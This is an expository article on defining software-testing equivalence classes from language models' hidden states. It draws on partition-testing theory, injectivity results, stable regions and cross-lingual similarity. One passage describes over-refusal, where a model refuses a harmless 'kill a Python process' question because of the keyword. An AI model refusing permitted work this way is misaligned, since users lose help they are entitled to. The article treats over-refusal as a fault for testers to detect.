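# Internal model representations as equivalence classes for testing prompts

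## Equivalence classes in software testing and hidden states in language models

Equivalence partitioning is a way of choosing software tests. A tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, tries a few members of each class, and assumes the results hold for the rest. The method is about as old as computing, and safety standards for cars and aircraft call for it. It is hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they accept any text and no document lists where their behavior changes. One response is to look for the classes inside the model, in the vectors of numbers it computes from a prompt. Whether a tester should trust these classes depends on the same assumption as in ordinary software testing, that results for a few members hold for the whole class.

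### Testing by representatives

Suppose a ticket website asks for the buyer's age. Its specification allows whole numbers from 0 to 120. Buyers under 16 pay the child fare, buyers from 16 to 64 the full fare, and older buyers the senior fare. The site must reject any other number. These rules give five equivalence classes: below 0, 0 to 15, 16 to 64, 65 to 120, and above 120. A tester might enter one value from each class, such as −4, 9, 40, 80 and 130. Those five tests cover 121 valid ages and infinitely many invalid ones. Most testers would add the values at the edges (−1, 0, 15, 16 and so on), because programmers make many of their mistakes there.

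Part 4 of *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, 2021), an international standard, defines an equivalence class as a "class of inputs or outputs that are expected to be treated similarly" by the thing under test. The similar treatment is only expected because the classes come from the specification, before anyone has run the program. The classes form what the standard calls a test model, which the tester uses to work out what the tests have to cover and then to write the test cases. The standard also includes a coverage measure for the classes, which lets a team report how much of its test model it has tested.

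Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the standard lists four methods for deriving unit tests: analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values, and error guessing. How strongly it recommends a method depends on the component's risk level, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes as a scale from A (lowest) to D (highest). According to Embitel, an automotive software supplier, the standard strongly recommends equivalence classes at levels B to D.

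Testing by equivalence class assumes that one member's result holds for the whole class. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, pointed out that this assumption takes two forms, depending on the tester's goal. A tester looking for errors assumes that any member of a class would expose an error as well as any other, while a tester seeking confidence assumes that one correct result makes the other members' results trustworthy too. Practical guidance tends to conflate the two. Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, for example, says that one test per partition is enough because the software treats all the values in it equivalently, but the tester doesn't yet know whether it does.

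Suppose the ticket site's programmer wrote "older than 16" where the specification says "16 or older". The tester enters 40, sees the full fare, and passes the whole class from 16 to 64. The bug goes unnoticed, and every 16-year-old gets a child ticket. *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) calls a subdomain, meaning a subset of the inputs, revealing if one failure in it implies that every member fails. Testing any one member of a revealing subdomain is therefore enough. The class from 16 to 64 isn't revealing for this bug because only 16 fails. Splitting it into 16 alone and 17 to 64 would produce two revealing classes.

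Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, defines equivalence classes so that testing one value in a class is equivalent to testing the others. To achieve this, Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report, proposed grouping inputs that drive the program along the same code path. This relation puts each input in exactly one class, whereas a relation such as "close to" may not, since A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C. But Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, had already explained why inputs that follow the same path may not get the same verdict. For example, a program that should square a number but doubles it has only one path, yet it gives the right answer for 2 and the wrong one for 3.

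Knowing a program's internals can still help. Ostrand and Balcer discuss a sorting program, where a tester working from experience might divide arrays by size into 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 should also put sizes below, at and above 256 in separate classes, a split they could not have inferred from the specification.

### How much a passed test is worth

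*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) makes the best-known case against inferring too much from partitions. It first describes an ideal partition, which groups inputs together only if they share both the output the specification requires and the output the program actually gives. The members of each class then either all pass or all fail, so passing one test from each class would establish that the program is correct. But a tester who could draw these classes would already know where the program goes wrong and would not need the tests. Real classes are cruder, and any large class that mixes passing and failing inputs leaves the tester searching for failures much as they would without the partition.

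Hamlet and Taylor then compared partition testing with random testing. If a program fails on a fraction θ of its inputs, n independent random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. The formula for partition testing uses a separate failure rate for each class. Building on an earlier simulation by Duran and Ntafos, Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, their failure rates and how uniform they were. Partition testing was usually more effective, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. In further simulations, partition testing had a clear advantage when some classes had failure rates far above the average. Making the classes more uniform made surprisingly little difference. So for finding bugs, a partition is most useful when it isolates a region where the program often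 fails.

A program that fails on 4% of its inputs will still pass 100 independent tests about 1.7% of the time, since 0.96^100 is roughly 0.017. Hamlet and Taylor therefore conclude that passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 4.6 million passed tests, drawn from the way people actually use it. Choosing the classes well doesn't make up that difference. If the classes really were homogeneous, 100 tests would be enough, but the confidence would then come from the evidence for homogeneity, which the passed tests don't provide.

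### A prompt has no ranges

The ticket site's classes came from a specification with numbers in it, which machine learning components tend to lack. Salay and colleagues observed that ISO 26262 assumes fully specified behavior, whereas a trained component has a training set, which is necessarily incomplete. Some tasks may be impossible to specify fully; nobody can write rules that identify every pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* argues that equivalence classes still apply where a partial specification exists. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) more cautiously uses the term "believed" equivalence classes, which hold for the tests run so far and may need splitting later.

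Class boundaries are even harder to find in text, which has no natural scale. Some applications can take a scale from the software they use. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. It builds its classes from that software's parameters. If the software takes a month as a number, then 1 to 12 is a valid class and 0 or 13 belongs to an invalid one, while the meaning of "last month" depends on the date. For a smart lock's guest-access function, a simplified version of the scheme has 14 classes, covering valid, invalid and underspecified requests. *INTENTEST* then rewords requests within a class, without changing the user's intent, to check whether the agent makes mistakes. The method is sensible, but it depends on the software's parameters, and an ordinary question to a chatbot has none.

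Consider four such questions.

| Request | Contains "kill" | Language | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | yes | English | to stop a program |
| How do I force a Python script to stop running? | no | English | to stop a program |
| Wie beende ich einen Python-Prozess? | no | German | to stop a program |
| How do I kill my neighbor and get away with it? | yes | English | to murder someone |

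Python is a programming language, and to "kill" a process means to stop a running program. Sorting by keyword groups the Python question with the murder request, and the Python question's paraphrase with the German translation. Sorting by language puts the German question by itself and the murder request with the two harmless English questions. Sorting by meaning groups the three programming questions and separates the murder request.

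Grouping prompts by meaning seems right for testing whether the model refuses, since a tester who tried only the murder request from the "kill" class and saw a refusal would have learned nothing about the Python question. For testing whether the model replies in the user's language, though, the German question needs its own class. Even for refusal, sorting by meaning describes what the model should do. A model that refuses prompts because they contain the word "kill" will refuse a harmless programming question, a fault known as over-refusal, and for that model the keyword marks a real boundary. A tester who samples only the paraphrase from the "meaning" class will miss this fault, just as the tester who entered 40 missed the 16-year-olds.

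A person can quickly sort four requests by meaning, but a test suite may contain many thousands.

### What a model computes from a prompt

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector it received. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 hidden states. The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token, and the model builds its answer by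 repeating this process one token at a time.

The choice of position matters because attention in models of this kind reaches only backward, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The Python question and the murder request are identical up to and including the word "kill", so their hidden states at that word are identical in every layer and can differ only from the next token on. Researchers who want a single vector for a whole prompt therefore usually take the hidden state at the last token, which the entire request can affect, or average over all positions. The layer matters too. Early layers stay close to the input text and late ones prepare the output, so much of the interest is in the middle layers, roughly the central third.

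Researchers most often compare two hidden states a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Raw values can mislead because hidden states often share a large common component. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding 5 to every entry gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a similarity of about 0.98. A high similarity between two paraphrases therefore means little without the similarity of unrelated prompts for comparison.

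Clustering turns such comparisons into groups. In k-means, a common method, the researcher picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k initial centers. It assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every prompt ends up in exactly one cluster, so the result is always a partition. But the partition is not evidence of real divisions in the data, because k-means also divides an evenly spread cloud of points into k clusters.

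A probe starts from labels instead. The researcher collects hidden states from prompts labeled, for example, harmful or harmless, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is often a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries with a threshold, so each prompt gets a number that is compared to a cutoff, much like the ticket site's age limits. If the probe does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information when it produces an answer.

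The proposal is to define a tester's equivalence classes using hidden states. The tester runs a large pool of prompts through the model, records a hidden state for each at a chosen layer and position, and groups the prompts by clustering, by region, or by how far they lie along some direction, such as one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A few prompts from each group then go through the full test, in which the model writes its answers and someone grades them. Recording the hidden states takes only one pass through the model per prompt, with no answer to generate or grade, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Ideally, the three programming questions land in one class and the murder request in another, without anyone having to list keywords or translate German. If the model does react to the word "kill", the classes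 might also show that by separating the Python question from its paraphrase, which sorting by meaning could not do. The method still assumes that the model treats prompts with similar hidden states similarly, since otherwise the tested prompts would not represent the rest of their class.

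## What it means for two prompts to be equivalent inside a model

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can get an answer on one run and a refusal on the next. If the model answers "How do I kill a Python process?" once and refuses its paraphrase once, the difference may come from the prompts or from chance. Comparing how often each outcome occurs is more reliable. Two prompts are behaviorally equivalent if the model's responses to them have the same distribution on the property being tested. For refusal, which is a yes-or-no property, this means the two prompts have the same refusal rate. Two prompts can be equivalent for refusal but not for reply language, as the Python question and its German translation may be.

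### Why "close enough" does not give classes

Having exactly the same refusal rate is an equivalence relation. If prompt A's rate equals B's and B's equals C's, then A's equals C's. But a tester can only estimate a rate from a limited number of answers. With 50 answers to a prompt whose true rate is 0.18, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, so the tester has to allow some tolerance when comparing rates.

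Suppose prompts A, B and C have refusal rates of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, and the tester treats rates within 0.10 of each other as the same. A matches B, and B matches C, but A and C are 0.16 apart and don't match. No set of equivalence classes can reproduce these matches, because putting B in the same class as both A and C would also put A and C in the same class.

The tester could group two prompts whenever a chain of matches links them, which would put A, B and C together. But with enough prompts at intermediate rates, this rule would also group a prompt the model never refuses with one it always refuses. Fixed bands, such as 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.30, avoid this problem and do form a partition. However, they separate rates of 0.199 and 0.201 while grouping 0.10 with 0.199, and the boundary at 0.20 isn't based on anything about the model. The tester could also turn off sampling so that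 the model always picks the most probable token. Each prompt would then have one answer, and the prompts would divide into those the model refuses and those it doesn't, but the results may not hold for users who get sampled answers.

### Why exact equality isolates every prompt

Chance doesn't affect hidden states, because the model computes them before it samples anything. But defining a class as all the prompts with the same hidden state would be far too strict. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. A function is called injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

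The proof assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The model's components must be real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes them exactly. Common smooth activation functions meet this condition. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

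For two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for instance by making an attention head copy the first token on which the prompts differ to the last position. Randomly drawn weights therefore make the two prompts collide, meaning they share the same hidden state, with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training almost surely creates no collisions either, because a gradient step can't turn a region of weights with volume into one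 without.

One can build exceptions by hand by giving two tokens identical embeddings, the vectors with which the model first replaces them. Swapping one token for the other then changes nothing inside the model. Real training also departs from the proof's assumptions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but noted that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training.

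The experiments suggest that these departures matter little for ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several models and found no collisions in about 5 billion comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also took the 10 prompts with the closest neighbors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of 100 prompts, including random strings of tokens, from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at every position of one layer.

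On a real computer, a hidden state can take only a limited number of values. At 16 bits per number, a state of 4,096 numbers can take 2^65,536. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and some of those prompts must collide, meaning they share a state. Coarser rounding can make collisions frequent enough to observe. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 reviews and web texts. He found no collisions at 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Prompts with the same rounded state do form a class, but the spacing of the rounding grid determines the classes, and he set that spacing from the largest number in each layer.

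Defining equivalence as exactly equal outputs has the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities. Under the same assumptions, two different prompts almost surely produce different probabilities, though the difference may be tiny. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed that the output probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation.

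Hidden states preserve every typo and every choice between synonyms, so a tester who wants classes with more than one member has to decide which differences to ignore. The theorem doesn't help with that choice, because it covers only whether two hidden states differ, not by how much. There are at least four ways to make the choice.

### Cells of a clustering

The simplest way to define equivalence is to treat two prompts as equivalent if their representations fall in the same cluster. Once k-means has converged, each center has a cell containing all the points closer to it than to any other center. A new prompt therefore also falls into exactly one class (apart from ties), and finding that class takes only k distance calculations.

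The model may behave differently on prompts in the same cell, because the clustering algorithm doesn't use the model's output. Two prompts in the same cell can also be farther apart than two in different cells. With centers at 0 and 10 on a line, the points 5.1 and 14 share a cell, while 4.9 and 5.1 belong to different ones. The cells depend on the tester's choice of the number of clusters, the layer, the token position and the measure of distance, as well as on the starting centers and the pool of prompts.

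Von Strauss found that hidden states get longer with depth, so a distance of 1 is a larger relative difference in an early layer than in a late one. He therefore divided distances by each layer's average hidden-state length before comparing them. Within a layer, k-means gives the most weight to the hidden-state entries that vary most, even if they don't affect the answer.

### Regions where the output barely changes

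A class could instead be a region of hidden-state space in which changing the hidden state has little effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The hidden states are the values of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

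One method moves in a straight line between the hidden states A and B of two prompts, taken at the last token after the first layer. It replaces A with the mixture A + α(B − A), where α takes 50 increasing values from 0 to 1. For each mixture, the model runs its remaining layers, and the method measures how far the last layer's hidden state has moved from its original value. If A and B lie in different stable regions, a plot of this distance against α should stay flat, jump, and flatten out again.

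In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve jumped between two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was", one ending with "very" and the other with "in". It was nearly straight between two versions of a sentence about a dusty book, one ending with "a cloud of mist" and the other with "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues concluded that similar prompts probably share a region and dissimilar ones don't. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the typical jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines.

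These results are suggestive, but they don't fully map the classes. Janiak and colleagues divided each of these curves by its final value, so every curve ends at 1 however much the output changed. A straight line therefore shows that the output didn't jump suddenly, but the two prompts may still lead to different outputs. The paper's illustrations covered three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and the contrast was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Similarity here also refers to the model's prediction of the next word. One dissimilar pair differs only in whether a woman picks up the phone to call "her" or "him", a small difference in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after one and a period after the other. A tester interested in refusal can't assume that the boundaries between refusing and complying match these next-word boundaries.

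Mixing the last hidden states of two prompts raises another difficulty, because the later layers still attend to the earlier tokens of the first prompt. If the prompts differ only in their last token, the walk from one hidden state to the other still ends at the second prompt's real output. If the prompts are unrelated, it ends at the output for a hybrid, with the second prompt's last hidden state and the first prompt's context. Whether two prompts share a region can therefore depend on which prompt's context the tester keeps.

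Later work suggests that the boundaries are less definite, because a region's edge depends on which two layers the tester compares. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the walk in GPT-2 Large and recorded the hidden states at every layer. The plateaus formed gradually, and the jumps between them were sharper when more layers separated the mixing from the measurement. Holding fixed the outputs of the small neural networks in each layer removed the plateaus, whereas fixing the attention outputs made little difference. Some pairs of prompts had no plateaus.

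How far a hidden state can move before the model's response changes noticeably also depends on the direction it moves. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the hidden state of a single prompt by increasing angles toward various directions, some of which represented concepts such as gender or wealth. They recorded the angle at which the response in a late layer passed a threshold. At first they used one threshold for all directions, but by one measure the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as responsive as the least. Some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each pair of directions instead. A tester who wants a single definition of "barely changes" would have the same problem.

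In Gemma-2-9B, turning toward the gender or wealth direction changed the late layer more than turning equally far toward a random one, for at least 63% of the starting prompts. This is a problem for k-means, which treats a given distance the same in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly studied mixtures of two directions. They fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve x^p + y^p = 1, where x and y are the push along each direction as a fraction of the push that would break the plateau alone. If concept directions had no special effect, p would be 2. It was about 2.3 for concept directions across six models and about 2 for random ones. The difference is consistent but small. An even mixture breaks the plateau when each push reaches 0.74 of its single-direction threshold if p is 2.3, and 0.71 if p is 2. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models correct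 small errors while preserving meaningful signals, though they acknowledge that the plateaus may have another cause.

The output changes little within a stable region by definition, but the tester still has to find the region. The threshold for "little" is arbitrary, and it brings back the problem with refusal rates, since many small changes can add up to a large one across a wide region. The regions may also not fill the space. Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that artificial hidden states lack the plateaus that surround real ones. That matters less to a tester, who only needs to classify real prompts, but there is no quick way to classify them. Walking between every pair in a pool of 1,000 prompts, with 50 steps per pair, takes about 25 million partial runs of the model. Janiak and colleagues did not estimate the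 number or size of the regions.

### Following directions that leave the output unchanged

If the output is a smooth function of the hidden state, we can use calculus to find the directions in which a small change to the hidden state doesn't affect the output. Let f be the part of the network from a chosen layer to the output, and let J be its Jacobian, the table of how fast each output number changes with each number in the hidden state. After a small step v in the hidden state, the squared change in the output is approximately vᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ. Mathematicians call G the pullback metric because it applies the measure of distance between outputs to the hidden states that produce them. The directions that leave the output unchanged are the eigenvectors of G with eigenvalue zero.

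The function f(x, y) = x + y has Jacobian (1, 1), which maps the direction (1, −1) to zero. A tester who starts at (2, 3) can move along that direction to (3, 2) or (10, −5), and the output stays at 5. The equivalence class of (2, 3) is the whole line x + y = 5.

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, applied this idea to transformers. Their algorithm SiMEC repeatedly computes G, picks a zero direction at random and takes a short step along it. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, picks a nonzero direction to leave the class. They started from the input embeddings, but the underlying theory, in Benfenati and Marta's *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), also covers the hidden states of any layer.

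The theory guarantees that two points in the same class have the same output, but two points with the same output can be in different classes, because a class has to be connected. For example, the function f(x, y) = x² equals 4 on the lines x = 2 and x = −2, but every path between them passes through points with a different output. Two prompts with identical behavior could be in different classes for the same reason. The tester would then run an unnecessary test but wouldn't be misled.

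The guarantee is weaker in practice because the algorithm takes straight steps, and classes are usually curved, as Benfenati and Marta showed in part II of the same work (2021). For example, the classes of the function x² + y² are circles. A step of 0.1 from (1, 0) along the zero direction leads to (1, 0.1), where the output is 1.01 instead of 1. Each further step of that size adds another 0.01, so the output doubles after 100 steps. Shorter steps drift less but take longer to cover the same distance. Benfenati and colleagues adjust the step to the eigenvalues at each point.

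They tested the algorithms on image classifiers and on two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in blanks or labels text. Over 1,000 steps on text, SiMEC never changed the order in which the model ranked its possible answers, so it stays within an equivalence class, at least for these small models. With larger steps, SiMExp changed the order more than three times on average.

For a tester, the larger problem is that the points along the path are vectors, not prompts. Benfenati and colleagues used a decoder to turn them back into text. In their printed example, which starts from an offensive sentence, the point SiMEC reached after 760 steps decodes to the original sentence. The class contains infinitely many vectors, but the search had not found a second sentence in it.

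The number of free directions also depends on which output the tester chooses. A classifier with three labels produces three probabilities that sum to 1, so at most two independent directions affect them. If the model represents each token with 768 numbers, as the standard BERT does, at least 766 directions are free. A chatbot produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and since these determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation, the last layer may have no free directions. The tester would then have to pick a coarser output, such as the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal word. Computing time is another obstacle, because it grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. One step for one token took about 0.3 seconds on a fast graphics processor.

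### Bands along one direction

The last way reduces each hidden state h to a single number. The tester picks a unit vector d, computes the projection h·d, and divides the resulting scale into bands.

The direction often comes from pairs of examples. For gender, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences over at least 30 pairs. For tests of refusal, the natural candidate is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

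Bands always form an ordered partition, so a tester can try prompts just above and below each cutoff. But prompts in the same band can differ in every other respect. If the direction d is (0.6, 0.8), the hidden states (5, 0) and (0, 3.75) both have a projection of 3, even though they are at right angles. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a band leaves 4,095 unconstrained. The cutoffs, the number of bands and the choice of examples are all arbitrary.

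Almost any two groups of prompts will yield a direction, whether or not it corresponds to anything the model represents. As a control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 40 directions from randomly paired texts. These had an average exponent p of 2.05, close to the 2.03 for purely random directions, compared with 2.42 for the concept directions in the same model. This suggests that the model responds differently to at least some concept directions than to arbitrary ones. The exponents don't show whether the refusal rate is uniform within a band along such a direction, which can only be determined from the model's answers.

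### Measuring disagreement within classes

All four methods produce groups that may or may not behave uniformly, so a tester needs a way to score them. One measure is within-class disagreement, the chance that two prompts drawn at random from the same class get different outcomes on the tested property. If a fraction p of a class gets refusals, the chance that one draw is a refusal and the other an answer is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). Averaging over the classes gives

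D = Σ w_k · 2p_k(1 − p_k),

where w_k is the share of all prompts that fall in class k and p_k is that class's refusal rate. D is 0 when every class is uniform and can't exceed 0.5.

Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 prompts, and the tester records one outcome for each. Different partitions then give these values:

| Partition | D |
|---|---|
| One class with all 1,000 prompts | 0.42 |
| 400 prompts with 240 refusals, and 600 with 60 refusals | 0.30 |
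| 300 refused prompts, and 700 answered ones | 0 |
| 500 pairs formed at random | about 0.21 |
| 1,000 classes of one prompt each | 0 |

The random pairs score better than the partition into 400 and 600, although the pairing uses no information about the model. A pair can only have a rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the many pairs that agree by chance count as uniform. In general, grouping prompts at random into classes of m multiplies D by about (m − 1)/m. When each prompt has its own class, p_k is always 0 or 1, so every term in the sum is zero and D is zero. Exact equality of hidden states would therefore get a perfect score, but the tester would still have to run every prompt.

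A comparison between partitions has to use the same number of classes, because 500 clusters would otherwise have an advantage over 10 keyword groups just from being more numerous, and they would also need 50 times as many tests. The tester should also fix the classes using one set of prompts and compute D on another. Random classes lose their advantage on new prompts, as long as enough prompts fall into each class to estimate its rate. If a class receives n new prompts, multiplying its term in D by n/(n − 1) corrects for the chance of drawing the same prompt twice, but a class that receives only one has no usable estimate.

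D cannot fall below the disagreement that sampling alone produces. If every prompt in a class has a refusal rate of 0.18, the prompts are behaviorally equivalent, yet two fresh answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.30. Dividing the prompts into different classes cannot reduce that figure. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from differences between prompts, the tester has to run some prompts several times.

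D can also be low because the outcome is rare. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to 1% of prompts, a single class containing every prompt already has a D of about 0.02. A partition that isolated those prompts would give the tester exactly what they were looking for, but it could lower D by at most about 0.02.

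## How close paraphrases and translations come in the middle layers

A tester who groups prompts by hidden states hopes that "How do I kill a Python process?" will be close to its English paraphrase and its German translation. Several research groups have measured these distances layer by layer, and they mostly find that sentences with the same meaning start far apart, come closest in the middle layers and move apart again before the output. To sort prompts into classes, the tester also needs to know which other prompts are just as close.

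### Paraphrases

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studied about 2,000 English sentences of 6 to 10 words in DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Each sentence had a paraphrase, which ChatGPT wrote under instructions to change the grammar, and a "syntax twin", which had an unrelated meaning but the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the paraphrase was "The rules must be followed with care" and one twin was "We can barely see the stars".

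The researchers represented each sentence as a single vector by taking the hidden states of its last few tokens and either averaging them or joining them end to end, which preserves word order. They then compared the neighborhoods of the originals with those of the paraphrases. For example, if sentence 12's nearest neighbor among the originals is sentence 40, they looked up where paraphrase 40 ranks among the neighbors of paraphrase 12. They also did this starting from the paraphrases. The score is 1 if nearest neighbors always correspond and 0 if the two sets of neighborhoods are unrelated. Pairing the sentences at random gave a score of about 0 in every layer, so the component that all hidden states share doesn't inflate the result.

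Syntax twins scored above 0.7 in every layer with joined vectors and above 0.4 with averaged ones. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. According to Acevedo and colleagues, the early layers still reflect the wording, which differs between paraphrases, and the model needs several layers to combine the words into a meaning. The smaller Qwen2-7B showed much the same curve. Scores in Gemma3-12B peaked much earlier and then dipped, so a tester can't assume that the best layer is at the same depth in every model.

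A score can look high even when the corresponding sentences are not close neighbors. With N sentences, the score is about 1 − 2r/N, where r is the average rank of the corresponding neighbor. For 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means an average rank of 300, although a few very distant neighbors can account for much of that. The twins also score high, so even in the middle layers, clustering might group "How do I kill a Python process?" with "How do I bake a chocolate cake?" because their grammar is nearly the same.

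To separate the two kinds of similarity, Acevedo and colleagues built an average for each. They translated every sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish and averaged the hidden states of the six translations. The words and grammar differ between the languages, so the average should retain mainly the meaning. Averaging sentences with the same grammar but different meanings should likewise retain mainly the grammar. They then removed from each sentence's vector X the part that lies along an average T, which leaves

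X − (X·T / |T|²) T.

For example, removing the direction (2, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Removing the meaning average made paraphrases much less similar, mostly in the central layers, while removing an unrelated sentence's meaning average had a smaller effect. Syntax twins kept most of their similarity when their meaning averages were removed. Removing the grammar average was less selective, because it also made paraphrases less similar. In the central layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's vector, measured after subtracting the mean of all sentences. K-means uses the whole vector, so most of what it compares comes from neither average.

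A retrieval test comes closer to what a tester needs. Acevedo and colleagues ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to each sentence and counted how often the right one was in the top three. The table gives the best result over all layers.

| Model | Full vector | Meaning average removed | Grammar average removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
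| Gemma3-12B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Guessing would succeed less than 0.2% of the time, so the hidden states clearly contain a lot of information about meaning. But for 45% of the sentences in Gemma3-12B, at least three paraphrases of other sentences were closer than the right one, even though those sentences were not selected to be confusing. Removing the grammar average helped in all three models, though the gain for Qwen2-7B was tiny and each figure comes from a single run. A tester could try the same step before clustering.

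Computer code allows a stricter test, since a programmer can change its spacing or variable names without changing what it does. *TokDrift* (2025) compared the hidden states of Qwen-32B before and after such rewrites. The similarity was usually highest in the middle layers and fell again at the last layer. But for some spacing changes, it stayed low even in the middle layers. Equivalence classes based on hidden states could therefore separate two programs that do the same thing.

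The choice of middle layer may matter less than these differences between models suggest. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) tracked which prompts were neighbors from one layer to the next in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia. Prompts changed neighbors rapidly in the first layers, kept them through a long middle phase, and changed them again near the output. Within that middle phase, two nearby layers should group prompts similarly.

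### Translations

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a language model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby hidden states, even if the inputs are in different languages or one is text and the other an image. They took the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain combines information from separate regions, such as those for sight and hearing. Raw similarities are hard to interpret, so they tested whether an English sentence's hidden state is more similar to that of its Chinese translation than to that of an unrelated Chinese sentence.

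Researchers ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, and compared the hidden states at each sentence's last token. The raw cosine similarities between translations were high. They were also higher than the average for mismatched pairs in the same layer, most clearly in the middle layers.

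They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers to turn their hidden states into next-token probabilities. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its hidden states between layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, showed the opposite pattern with English text. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear bias toward any of them, yet its hidden states for translations also became similar. This similarity therefore doesn't depend on a model translating everything into English.

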